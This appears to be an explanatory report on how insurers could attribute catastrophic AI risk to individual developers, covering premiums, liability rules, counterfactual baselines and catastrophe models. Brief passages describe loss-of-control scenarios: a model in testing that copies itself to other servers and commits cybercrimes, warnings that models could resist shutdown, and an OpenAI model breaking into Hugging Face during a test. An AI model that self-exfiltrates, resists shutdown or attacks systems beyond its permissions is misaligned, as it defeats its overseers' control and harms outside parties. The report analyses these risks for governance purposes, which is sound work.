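# Attributing catastrophic AI risk to individual developers for insurance pricing

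## Why insurers would want a separate price for each AI developer

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies and many outside researchers think such models could help cause disasters costing billions of dollars or more. Liability insurance is a common way to handle such a risk. A company pays an insurer a yearly premium, and the insurer pays the people the company harms. Attributing catastrophic AI risk to individual developers means estimating how much each one adds to the chance of a very large loss, so that an insurer could charge each of them accordingly.

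### What goes into a premium

Suppose a chemical plant has a 4 percent chance each year of a spill that costs its neighbours $5 million and a 1 percent chance of an explosion that costs them $50 million, and that the two never happen in the same year. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives $200,000 for the spill and $500,000 for the explosion, so the expected loss is $700,000 a year. An insurer that charged exactly this would break even on average but might go bankrupt in a bad year. It therefore adds a loading, which is an extra charge for uncertainty, the capital it must hold in reserve, expenses and profit. With a loading of 40 percent, the premium is $980,000.

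Insurers also set a policy limit, the most that a policy will pay. If the plant can get a limit of only $30 million, the victims of an explosion must seek the other $20 million from the plant, and the insured part of the expected loss falls to $500,000. Several insurers often share a large limit in layers. Here one insurer might pay the first $10 million of any loss and another the next $20 million. The lower layer has an expected loss of $300,000 and the upper layer $200,000.

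Suppose the engineers were wrong and the true chance of the explosion is 2 percent. The lower layer's expected loss rises by a third, to $400,000, while the upper layer's doubles. Catastrophe cover consists mostly of upper layers, so its price depends on the probability of events that insurers have seldom or never observed.

### Why one price for everybody works badly

A risk-proportional premium rises and falls with the insured's own expected loss. Insurers like such premiums because they reduce two problems, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurers counter it with inspections, safety conditions, deductibles (the first part of a loss, which the insured pays) and lower prices for careful customers. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance.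 If one plant has an expected loss of $200,000 and another $1.2 million, and the insurer charges both $700,000, the safer plant may well go without cover, leaving the insurer with the customer on whom it loses money. A government can keep the safer plant insured by making cover compulsory, but that plant would then subsidize the riskier one, and neither would lower its premium by becoming safer.

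A developer also has too little financial reason to prevent losses larger than it could pay for. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. A court judgment beyond its assets costs such a firm nothing extra. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. A safety measure that halves the chance would reduce the expected harm by $10 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $1 million. If the measure costs $5 million a year, a developer that considers only money will not adopt it.

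If the same developer insures the full $20 billion at a price equal to expected loss, its premium is $20 million a year. The safety measure lowers the premium to $10 million, which leaves the developer $5 million a year better off after paying for the measure. This is the main argument for risk-proportional premiums in AI, and it depends on the insurer noticing the measure and judging its effect correctly. An insurer that cannot tell this developer from a more careless one charges $20 million either way. The measure then saves the developer nothing, whereas it would have saved $1 million with no insurance at all.

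Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that research on environmental liability supports the basic mechanism: firms with too few assets to pay large claims take less care, and compulsory insurance can help. The insurance has to be compulsory because a firm that couldn't pay a large claim has no reason to buy cover against it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI, but the company did not fund the study.

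He thinks the main trouble with frontier developers is their race for market share, which makes it easy to put off thinking about rare disasters, rather than their thin balance sheets. Safety research costs the company that does it but also helps its competitors. An accident at one company would damage the reputation of all. And the company most willing to press ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer is not in that race, and its yearly premium puts a price on a disaster that managers might otherwise treat as remote.

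The best-known sceptics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, looked at how insurers had fared with cyberattacks and concluded that liability insurers would probably not price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, answers that crude prices would still do some good, because premiums based on a company's size, sector and scale of deployment rise with the amount of risky activity it undertakes, which discourages excess. However, a developer charged by volume can cut its premium by selling less but not by selling something safer, and a careful company with many customers would pay more than a reckless one with few. Insurers can also refuse cover to companies that lack certain safeguards, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication, but this gives companies no reason to exceed the minimum.

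### Which catastrophes

Most losses from AI so far have been of a kind that insurers understand. A chatbot invents a refund policy, or a publisher sues over the text that a developer used for training. Trout sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers or outsiders, and by whether the losses are small and frequent or rare, sudden and larger than about $100 million. The rare, large losses are the concern here, above all when they fall on outsiders. Four kinds recur in the literature:

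- a biological attack that an AI model helped somebody to prepare;
- a cyberattack of unusual scale that a model carried out or made possible;
- the failure of critical infrastructure, such as power or payment systems;
- loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it.

Trout's example of the last is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Anthropic warns its investors of much the same dangers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company mentions cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warns that models could "resist shutdown".

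Catastrophic AI risks differ from familiar claims in what an insurer can learn beforehand. Copyright suits and chatbot errors leave a record of cases and costs, but there is no such record for AI-enabled pandemics. Customers who suffer from a bad product also take their business elsewhere, which gives the developer a reason to fix it whether or not it has insurance. The victims of an AI-enabled pandemic would mostly not be customers, so they could not do this. Size alone is a less useful distinction, since Trout classes copyright infringement among small and frequent losses, yet Anthropic has settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

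Insurable losses also have an upper limit. The law firm Hunton writes in *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* that harm on a civilizational scale would make insurance largely irrelevant. Trout likewise treats human extinction as uninsurable, but expects precautions against lesser disasters to lower that risk too. Trout puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage at tens of billions, and the coronavirus pandemic at about $16 trillion for the United States alone. Only the first two are close to what insurers can pay.

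### The market in October 2026

Very little cover of this sort is on sale. In an October Wall Street Journal report, which also appeared as Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers that specialise in AI said the biggest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), offers cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but nobody sells it. These insurers have AI policies to sell, so their liability figures deserve some scepticism. The low limits are easier to confirm. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International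 Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a similar range of $25 million to $50 million per customer. It puts OpenAI's total cover at roughly $300 million, based on press reports.

Anthropic's registration statement for its planned public share offering, published on 26 October, warns that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to a passage quoted in the National Law Review. The company also says it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also discloses uncapped promises to compensate others and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, and notes that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion settlement.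 Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves against shareholder suits, so the passage is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with what brokers and insurers say.

Insurers are starting to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Most of these policies don't mention AI, so insurers provide "silent" cover that they never priced. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is silent. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI this year. Hunton cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in filings for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of 2026, and CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. Marsh, the largest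 insurance broker, has written to leading insurers to call the exclusions a backward step and will advise its clients to go elsewhere. The dispute matters less for catastrophes, because existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Trout looked at the largest property and casualty policies in existence, those of airlines and nuclear operators, and found that their limits are in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several such policies at once, and he concludes that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one firm. This is a rough ceiling drawn from other industries, and OpenAI's reported $300 million in coverage is 1.5 percent of it.

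Trout then used the same $20 billion to test whether frontier developers are judgment-proof. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could plainly pay such a sum. In 2025 he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought that many smaller companies could not pay. Anthropic now appears richer, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as showing $131 billion on hand, more than six times the test amount. The textbook argument that insurance makes a poor company behave as if it were rich therefore fits the richest developers badly for losses up to $20 billion. Every developer is judgment-proof for a loss on the scale of the pandemic, but commercial insurance runs out at much smaller losses. For the largest developers, insurance could still change who monitors the risk and how early its cost appears in the accounts.

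### Proposals for compulsory cover

Developers may not want this cover and insurers do not offer it, so some writers want governments to require it. Trout proposes a narrow, deep mandate. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to named catastrophes, but with limits of about $2 billion or more and no exclusions for biological weapons or infrastructure failure. He would bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because no outsider judges the risk of a company that insures itself. He contrasts this with a broad, shallow mandate, say $100 million for every firm that builds or uses AI, under which insurers would compete for customers and mostly wait to learn the right price from losses.

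Trout acknowledges that his plan has a supply problem. From conversations with insurers, he expects a few of them to sell limits of a few hundred million dollars at 6 to 10 percent of the limit per year, and the market to fail much past $500 million. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent. If the AI price reflected only expected losses, insurers would be expecting to pay out the full limit once every 10 to 17 years, but a large part of the price is probably an extra charge for how little they know about the risk. Trout would therefore press developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, or else force insurers into a joint pool, as happened with nuclear power. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report with many co-authors from insurers and AI companies, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about ordinary AI cover, for which they think limits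 in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For extreme cases they too want special arrangements, including a developers' mutual, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

Even a functioning insurance mandate might change the largest companies' behavior only a little. A $2 billion limit at 6 to 10 percent would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Hindustan Times gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, so the premium would be about half a percent of annual sales at that rate. A one-third discount for unusual care would be worth $40 million to $67 million, which could pay for substantial safety work but would hardly be enough to determine whether a company releases a model. The discount is also the part of the price that requires the insurer to tell developers apart.

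To set a separate price for each developer, an insurer would have to decide which losses count and what hypothetical scenario to use as the baseline for measuring a developer's contribution to them. It would need an estimate of the risk from all developers together, and evidence that distinguishes each developer's risk from the others'. Developers share suppliers, methods and weaknesses, so it would also have to model accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once, and choose a rule for dividing the risk that cannot be attributed to any single company. It could then turn each developer's share into a premium, with a loading and a limit, and would have to check the premiums against later events. Where the evidence is not enough to distinguish developers, insurers and governments need some other basis for charging them.

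## Deciding which losses count and what a developer's contribution is compared with

Two insurers could agree on every fact about a developer and still quote prices that differ fivefold, because one pays only what a court awards and the other pays whenever a listed disaster happens anywhere in the industry. Before estimating anything, an insurer therefore has to decide which events it covers and whether it is pricing the harm a developer causes or the harm the law will make the developer pay for. It also has to choose a counterfactual baseline, an imagined world without the developer or with a safer version of it, against which to measure the developer's contribution.

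### What counts as an event

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, took the nuclear industry as a model and proposed a legal category of "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. A law could define them by a monetary threshold, a kind of technical failure, a type of threat such as biological weapons, or a target such as critical infrastructure. Trout's wording includes near misses, which suits a regulator that wants reports of them, but a liability insurer has nobody to compensate after a near miss.

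Developers and legislators define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, uses the term for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and says that the company addresses statutory definitions elsewhere. It gives the example of California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. OpenAI warns in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, that its own safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently. An insurer that multiplied a probability from a developer's safety report by a loss defined in its own insurance policy could easily be combining two different events.

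A size threshold needs a rule for what counts as one event. Suppose a flaw in a model lets criminals lock the records of 40 hospitals, and each hospital loses $30 million. Under a policy with a $100 million threshold, no loss qualifies if each hospital is treated separately, but the whole campaign qualifies if it is treated as one event with a $1.2 billion loss. Property insurers have the same problem with storms, and many use an hours clause, which groups all the damage within, say, 72 hours. Such a clause might not work well for AI incidents. In July an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test with its safety filters switched off. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) puts the campaign at about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, so a 72-hour clause would split it into two events. The model was also unreleased (Axios, *OpenAI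 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so a policy that covered only products on sale would not cover the incident.

The insurer also has to decide which date determines whether a policy covers a loss. A developer might release a model in 2026, have a copy stolen in 2027, see criminals use it in 2029 and be sued in 2031. The 2029 insurer would pay under an occurrence policy, which covers harm that happens during the policy year, while the 2031 insurer would pay under a claims-made policy, which covers claims that arrive during the year. Product liability, as Hilbert describes it, depends on whether the product was defective when it was sold, which is a third date. Whichever date the insurer uses, one model adds risk that several years of premiums have to cover, and a developer that has published its model for download can't end that risk by withdrawing it.

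### Which fact makes the insurer pay

An event definition also needs a trigger, the condition that obliges the insurer to pay. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, compares three. A court award is accurate but slow, and it requires persuading a court that the particular firm is responsible. A measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own, allows quick payment without a finding of fault, but if the bond covers one developer, somebody must still establish that the system was that developer's. An industry-wide index triggers payment once total losses from AI pass a set level, which avoids having to name a firm but still requires deciding which losses AI caused.

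The expected loss on a developer's cover depends on what triggers a payout, even when the danger the developer poses stays the same. Suppose developer X buys $1 billion of cover, and every qualifying AI disaster is large enough to use up the whole limit. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of such a disaster somewhere in the industry. X's model is responsible in 40 percent of cases, investigators can prove this three times in four, and courts then hold X liable two times in three. An index trigger pays after any qualifying disaster, so the chance of a payout is 1 percent and the expected loss is $10 million a year. A measured-event trigger that always works pays only when X's model is responsible, so the chance falls to 0.4 percent and the expected loss to $4 million. If a payout requires a court award, the figures are 0.2 percent and $2 million.

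AI Frontiers warns that an index could weaken the incentive to be safe, because developers would share the costs of each other's failures. How much weaker depends on how they split those costs. If X halves its own risk, the industry's chance of a disaster falls from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. An X that holds its own $1 billion bond on the index saves $2 million a year, the same as it would save with a measured event, provided investors notice the improvement. If five developers split the cost of a single bond equally, X saves only $400,000. The proposal would address this with a surcharge based on each developer's safety practices, which again requires telling developers apart. It also includes a mixed design in which a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. Victims would know early that the money exists, but they would still have to wait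 for a court.

### Harm caused and harm paid for

A tax on risk, or any other charge meant to make developers pay for the harm they cause others, should be based on that harm. A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, which can be a very different amount. Weil and Arnold (2025) use this difference to argue against relying on compulsory insurance alone in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments for the Institute for Law & AI. If legislators shield developers from suits, or victims rarely sue, premiums stop tracking risk, no matter how many firms must carry insurance.

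They also consider a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. They prefer liability, which applies after the harm has happened, and they expect that harms can generally be traced to particular AI systems. But an insurer also has to set its price in advance, so if officials cannot measure a developer's risk well enough to tax it, an underwriter will have much the same trouble. Tracing harm to a particular system is plausible when the misuse leaves records on a developer's servers, but less so when an attacker consulted several models or ran a downloaded copy on a private machine.

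Suppose that tracing always fails. Each year there is a 0.5 percent chance that X's model helps an attacker to cause a $900 million loss, a 0.3 percent chance that Y's does and a 0.2 percent chance that Z's does, never two in the same year. Afterwards nobody can tell which model it was. All three companies were careless to some degree, so a court could hold any of them at fault. X has 20 percent of the market, Y has 30 percent and Z has 50 percent. Each of them could afford to pay the whole $900 million. The expected harm that each one causes is fixed, but the amount that it can expect to pay depends on the legal rule:

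| Expected amount, $ million a year | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Paid if the victim must prove whose model it was | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid under joint and several liability | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Paid under market-share liability | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Paid under proportional liability | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The second row is the ordinary rule in civil cases. The victim must show that a given defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and even X, at exactly 50 percent, falls just short. A court that used a slightly lower standard would hold X liable for the whole $9 million. American radiation-exposure compensation, which Hilbert cites as a precedent for dealing with uncertain causes, has such a standard and pays once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the illness.

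Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any one of the liable parties, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Courts use it when several parties together cause a harm that can't be divided among them. The California Supreme Court extended it to cases where the cause is uncertain in Summers v. Tice (1948), where two hunters had fired carelessly towards a third and nobody could tell whose pellet hit his eye. The table assumes that the three companies end up with equal shares. If X and Y could pay only $100 million each, Z would have to pay the other $700 million, and its expected payment would rise from $3 million to $7 million a year. Z's insurer would then mostly be pricing X and Y's carelessness and inability to pay.

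Market-share liability comes from Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), in the same court. Doctors had prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and years later some of the women's daughters developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let them sue the makers of a substantial share of the supply. Each maker owed the fraction of the damages that matched its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills the mother took. This rule is reasonable for DES because the companies used the same formula and each sale carried about the same danger. AI models differ in their safeguards, so market share mostly measures how many customers a developer has, and in the table it reverses the true order.

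Under proportional liability, each party pays according to the probability that it caused the harm. Britain's highest court adopted a version of this rule in Barker v Corus (2006), for workers who had developed a cancer caused by asbestos after several employers exposed them to it. Parliament restored joint and several liability for that disease within months. An insurer of these employers could have priced the risk correctly under one rule and then had to pay claims under the other.

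The liability rules also affect who gains by becoming safer. If X halved its risk, it would prevent $2.25 million of expected harm a year. X would save all of that under proportional liability, but only $750,000 under joint and several liability and $450,000 under market-share liability. However, proportional liability requires a court to know the same probabilities that an insurer is struggling to estimate.

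Trout wants liability for critical occurrences to be capped, strict (victims need not prove fault) and exclusive (only the developer pays, not the companies that use its model). Exclusive liability spares insurers from paying on several policies for the same accident. It worked for nuclear power partly because a reactor has one obvious operator. It would settle a dispute between a developer and its business customers, but if an attacker used two developers' models, a court would still need one of the rules above.

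### Three worlds to compare with

Everything so far took for granted that X, Y and Z each cause a definite amount of harm. That amount is the difference between the expected loss in the actual world and the expected loss in the baseline:

contribution = expected loss as things are − expected loss in the baseline

Suppose an attacker needs an AI model's help to shut down a payment system, which would cause a $6 billion loss. Developers X, Y and Z each offer a model that could provide that help. The attacker uses X's and succeeds. If no developer had offered such a model, there would have been no loss, so compared with that world X contributed the whole $6 billion. If only X had been absent, the attacker would have used Y's model, so X contributed nothing. X's contribution is also zero compared with a world where it had better safeguards, because the attacker would again have gone to Y, or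 one where an equally careless rival had taken over its customers, because the attacker would have used the rival's model. By the same reasoning Y and Z contributed nothing either, so none of the $6 billion is attributed to any developer. This is a case of overdetermination, in which the loss would have happened even if any one contributor had been absent.

The law has partial answers. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, courts generally treat whoever negligently started either one as a cause. The payment case differs because Y and Z never helped anybody, but a wrongdoer still can't usually escape liability by pointing out that someone else was ready to commit the same wrong. A liability insurer should therefore expect X to owe the $6 billion if its carelessness made the attack possible, even if an economist puts X's contribution at zero.

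Safeguards usually stop some attackers and not others, which gives less extreme answers. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody attempts the attack, and that the attacker tries all three models if necessary. X's safeguards stop 40 percent of attempts, and Y's and Z's stop 90 percent each. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all three hold is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 32.4 percent. An attempted attack therefore succeeds 67.6 percent of the time, and the expected loss is $40.6 million a year.

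| Baseline | Expected loss there, $ million | X's contribution, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| No developer offers a capable model | 0 | 40.6 |
| X is absent | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| X has safeguards as good as Y's | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| A rival as careless as X replaces it | 40.6 | 0 |

Independence is a generous assumption, because a trick that defeats one model often works on others. If every trick that worked on Y or Z also worked on X, removing X would still reduce the risk considerably, but removing Y or Z would not reduce it at all.

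Comparing with a world without X attributes to X the harm that its presence in the market adds, including harm that nobody knows how to prevent. This is close to the idea behind strict liability. The drawback for pricing is that X's figure can change even if X does nothing. If Y and Z became impossible to misuse, X's contribution would rise from $29.2 million to $36 million, and if they dropped their safeguards, it would fall to zero. The comparison also leaves out any good X's model does, such as helping banks find weaknesses before attackers do.

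Comparing X with a developer that has good safeguards charges X only for the losses it could have avoided. Courts make a similar comparison when they look for a reasonable alternative design, a safer version that the maker could have sold instead. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives this approach some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrict their models. But someone has to define good safeguards. And if X met that standard, its contribution would be zero even though $16.3 million of expected loss remained, some of which X's insurer might have to pay. The $24.3 million is the right basis for a discount that rewards X for improving, but it is too low to be the whole premium if X is strictly liable.

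### "A competitor would have done it anyway"

Developers sometimes use the third baseline, replacement by a rival, to argue that their own contribution is small. Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. If we withdrew, the people who misuse our model would turn to a competitor's.
2. The competitor's model would help them as much and as soon.
3. The competitor's safeguards would stop them no more often than ours do.
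4. Our own conduct does not make competitors more capable or less careful.
5. A developer should pay only for harm that would not otherwise have happened.

The first is plausible for a determined attacker and less so for an opportunist who gives up after one refusal. The second fails for a company with a clear lead. An insurer could partly check the third by testing the models. In the example, X could not claim it, because Y and Z stop far more attacks than X does.

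The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. A developer that releases a stronger model shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. Making the argument may also influence competitors. When Anthropic loosened its safety commitments in February, partly because competitors might not match them, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, included the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Liability law mostly rejects the fifth premise, so a getaway driver gains little by showing that other drivers were available.

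In the case where all three models would have helped the attacker, every developer can argue that its own model made no difference. X can say that the attacker would have used Y's model, Y can say Z's, and Z can say X's. Each is right about what would have happened if only its model had refused, but if all three had refused, there would have been no loss. An insurer that accepted all three arguments would collect nothing for a risk of $6 billion. The insurer needs a way to divide the loss that doesn't depend on removing one developer while the others remain. One option is the Shapley share, which averages the risk a developer adds over every order in which the developers could appear.

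Charging every developer for its risk also weakens the argument's factual premises, because it gives Y and Z more reason to refuse the attacker whom X turns away. This works only for developers that the same law or the same insurers can reach. A foreign competitor that pays nothing could still serve the attacker.

A careful developer can make a better version of the argument. If Y left the market and a rival as careless as X replaced it, the expected loss would rise from $40.6 million to $51.4 million, so Y's contribution compared with that replacement is minus $10.8 million. Anthropic argues similarly that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reason for a government to want Y in business, but Y's insurer still has to pay when an attacker gets past Y's safeguards.

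### What the developers' own policies provide

Two developers have written the comparison with competitors into their safety policies. In the version of its policy effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This definition depends heavily on the word "unavoidably", since Anthropic can't avoid those risks but the companies that create them could.

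The policy attaches conditions to the marginal argument. Anthropic must report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and acknowledge when it considers a model significantly risky in absolute terms even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal analysis to go ahead, it must also publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to press for regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

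Anthropic says that its previous policy committed it to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever others did. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of personal views on the change, the older versions already included a warning that Anthropic might revise its main commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The new policy keeps some firm promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, broadly one that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them. So Anthropic gives up the replacement argument when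 its second or third premise is plainly false, but can still use it in the many cases in between.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Separately, the internal group that reviews safeguards considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether protections are sufficient.

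The first condition is, oddly, least restrictive when a competitor's safeguards are worst, as the payment-system example shows. If Y cut its safeguards from stopping 90 percent of attempts to stopping 50 percent, it would still be more protective than X, but the expected loss would rise from $40.6 million to $49.2 million, and the cut would presumably violate the condition. If X had no safeguards, every attack would already succeed, and Y could cut its own by any amount without raising the expected loss. If Y did cut to 50 percent and X later improved to 90 percent, the expected loss would fall only to $35.7 million, instead of $16.3 million, until Y restored its protection.

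OpenAI's wording may change. Axios reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting the framework, although OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still linked to the existing one. The absolute assessment is the useful part of both policies for an insurer, because claims are brought against the developer whose model the attacker used. A low marginal figure could therefore be accurate and still lead to a premium that is far too low.

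### Stolen, altered and resold models

Theft clearly shows how the baselines differ. If the developer had never built the model, there would have been nothing to steal, and if it had protected the files well, the thief would probably have failed. Anthropic treats theft as the developer's problem, recommending that each developer argue that neither ordinary use of a model nor theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work, will make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. There is less agreement on what counts as good protection. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard is meant to stop. An insurer that used that standard as its baseline would attribute none of the loss to the developer if such an insider stole the weights.

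The gap between the harm a developer helps cause and the harm it pays for is widest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Someone who removes the safeguards and plans an attack is using a tool that would not exist without the developer. Yet Hilbert argues that when others remove the safeguards, responsibility should shift from the developer to them, and he thinks adequate warnings could shift it further. His argument mainly concerns models that customers access over the internet, where the developer can still cut them off. OpenAI treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new safety assessment. An open model with weak safeguards also makes it easier for every other developer to argue that its own model made little difference, since attackers could have used the open one instead.

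When a company deploys a product built on another developer's model and the product causes harm, it may be unclear whose insurance policy covers the loss. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the firm's own liability is fairly clear, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer owes anything. Hilbert notes that in a recent American case over a teenager's suicide, Google remained a defendant even though it did not run the chatbot, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. An insurer that covers both the developer and the deployer could end up paying twice for one event. An insurer that covers only the developer has to guess how often courts will hold it liable for harm caused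 by a deployer's product.

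## Estimating the total risk from all developers

The examples so far assumed a probability, such as a 1 percent yearly chance of an attempted attack on a payment system. An insurer has to estimate that number, and for AI catastrophes it has no past losses to average. Insurers face a milder version of this problem with hurricanes, because a century of records contains few of the worst storms, so they use catastrophe models. These are computer programs that simulate thousands of possible years and count how often large losses occur. Trout and colleagues want modelling firms, universities and regulators to build such models for AI, as the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have done for cyberattacks.

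### From scenarios to a loss curve

A modeller without loss records starts by listing scenarios and breaking each into the steps that must happen before anyone suffers a loss. The modeller then estimates the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that a group seriously attempts to disable a power grid with an AI model's help, a 50 percent chance that it gets into the operator's network, and a 40 percent chance that it then reaches the equipment that controls the power. Multiplying the three gives 1 percent a year. The modeller also needs a distribution of losses for each scenario, since some blackouts last hours and others weeks.

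A computer then simulates 100,000 years. For each year, it randomly draws which scenarios happen and what they cost, then adds up the losses. The average yearly total is the expected loss. The 1,000th-largest total is the 1-in-100 loss, which a year has a 1 percent chance of reaching, and the 400th-largest is the 1-in-250 loss. Insurers call these exceedance losses and use them to decide how much capital to hold.

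The small model below uses invented numbers. It assumes that no two scenarios occur in the same year, so the arithmetic can be done by hand.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Possible losses | Expected loss, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass cyberattack | 3% | $0.5 billion (70%) or $3 billion (30%) | 37.5 |
| Infrastructure failure | 1% | $2 billion (60%) or $20 billion (40%) | 92 |
| Biological attack | 0.1% | $10 billion (50%) or $500 billion (50%) | 255 |
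| All three | 4.1% | | 384.5 |

The yearly chance of a loss of $20 billion or more is 0.45 percent, and the chance of a loss of $3 billion or more is 1.4 percent. The 1-in-250 loss is therefore $20 billion, and the 1-in-100 loss is $3 billion.

Biological attacks account for two-thirds of the expected loss but hardly affect the exceedance losses. Doubling their chance from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent would raise the expected loss to $639.5 million but leave the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 losses unchanged. A regulator who watched only those two figures would miss the scenario that does the most damage. Insurers are less exposed to this scenario because they would not pay for most of the damage. If they paid a combined maximum of $20 billion for any one event, their expected loss would be $144.5 million a year, and doubling the chance of a biological attack would add only $15 million.

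The number of simulated years matters because the worst losses are so rare. A run of 10,000 years would contain the $500 billion loss about five times, but could easily contain it twice or eight times. It would then add $100 million or $400 million to the estimated average annual loss, instead of the correct $250 million. Simulating more years reduces this error but does not correct a wrong probability in the table.

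### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

One of the first systematic attempts to supply such probabilities for AI came from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of people using AI to attack computer systems. The attackers range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments, through ransomware gangs, to a state that cuts off power to about a million customers. Each model multiplies four factors:

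expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues calculated the chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each step, assuming that an attack fails if any required step fails. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines.

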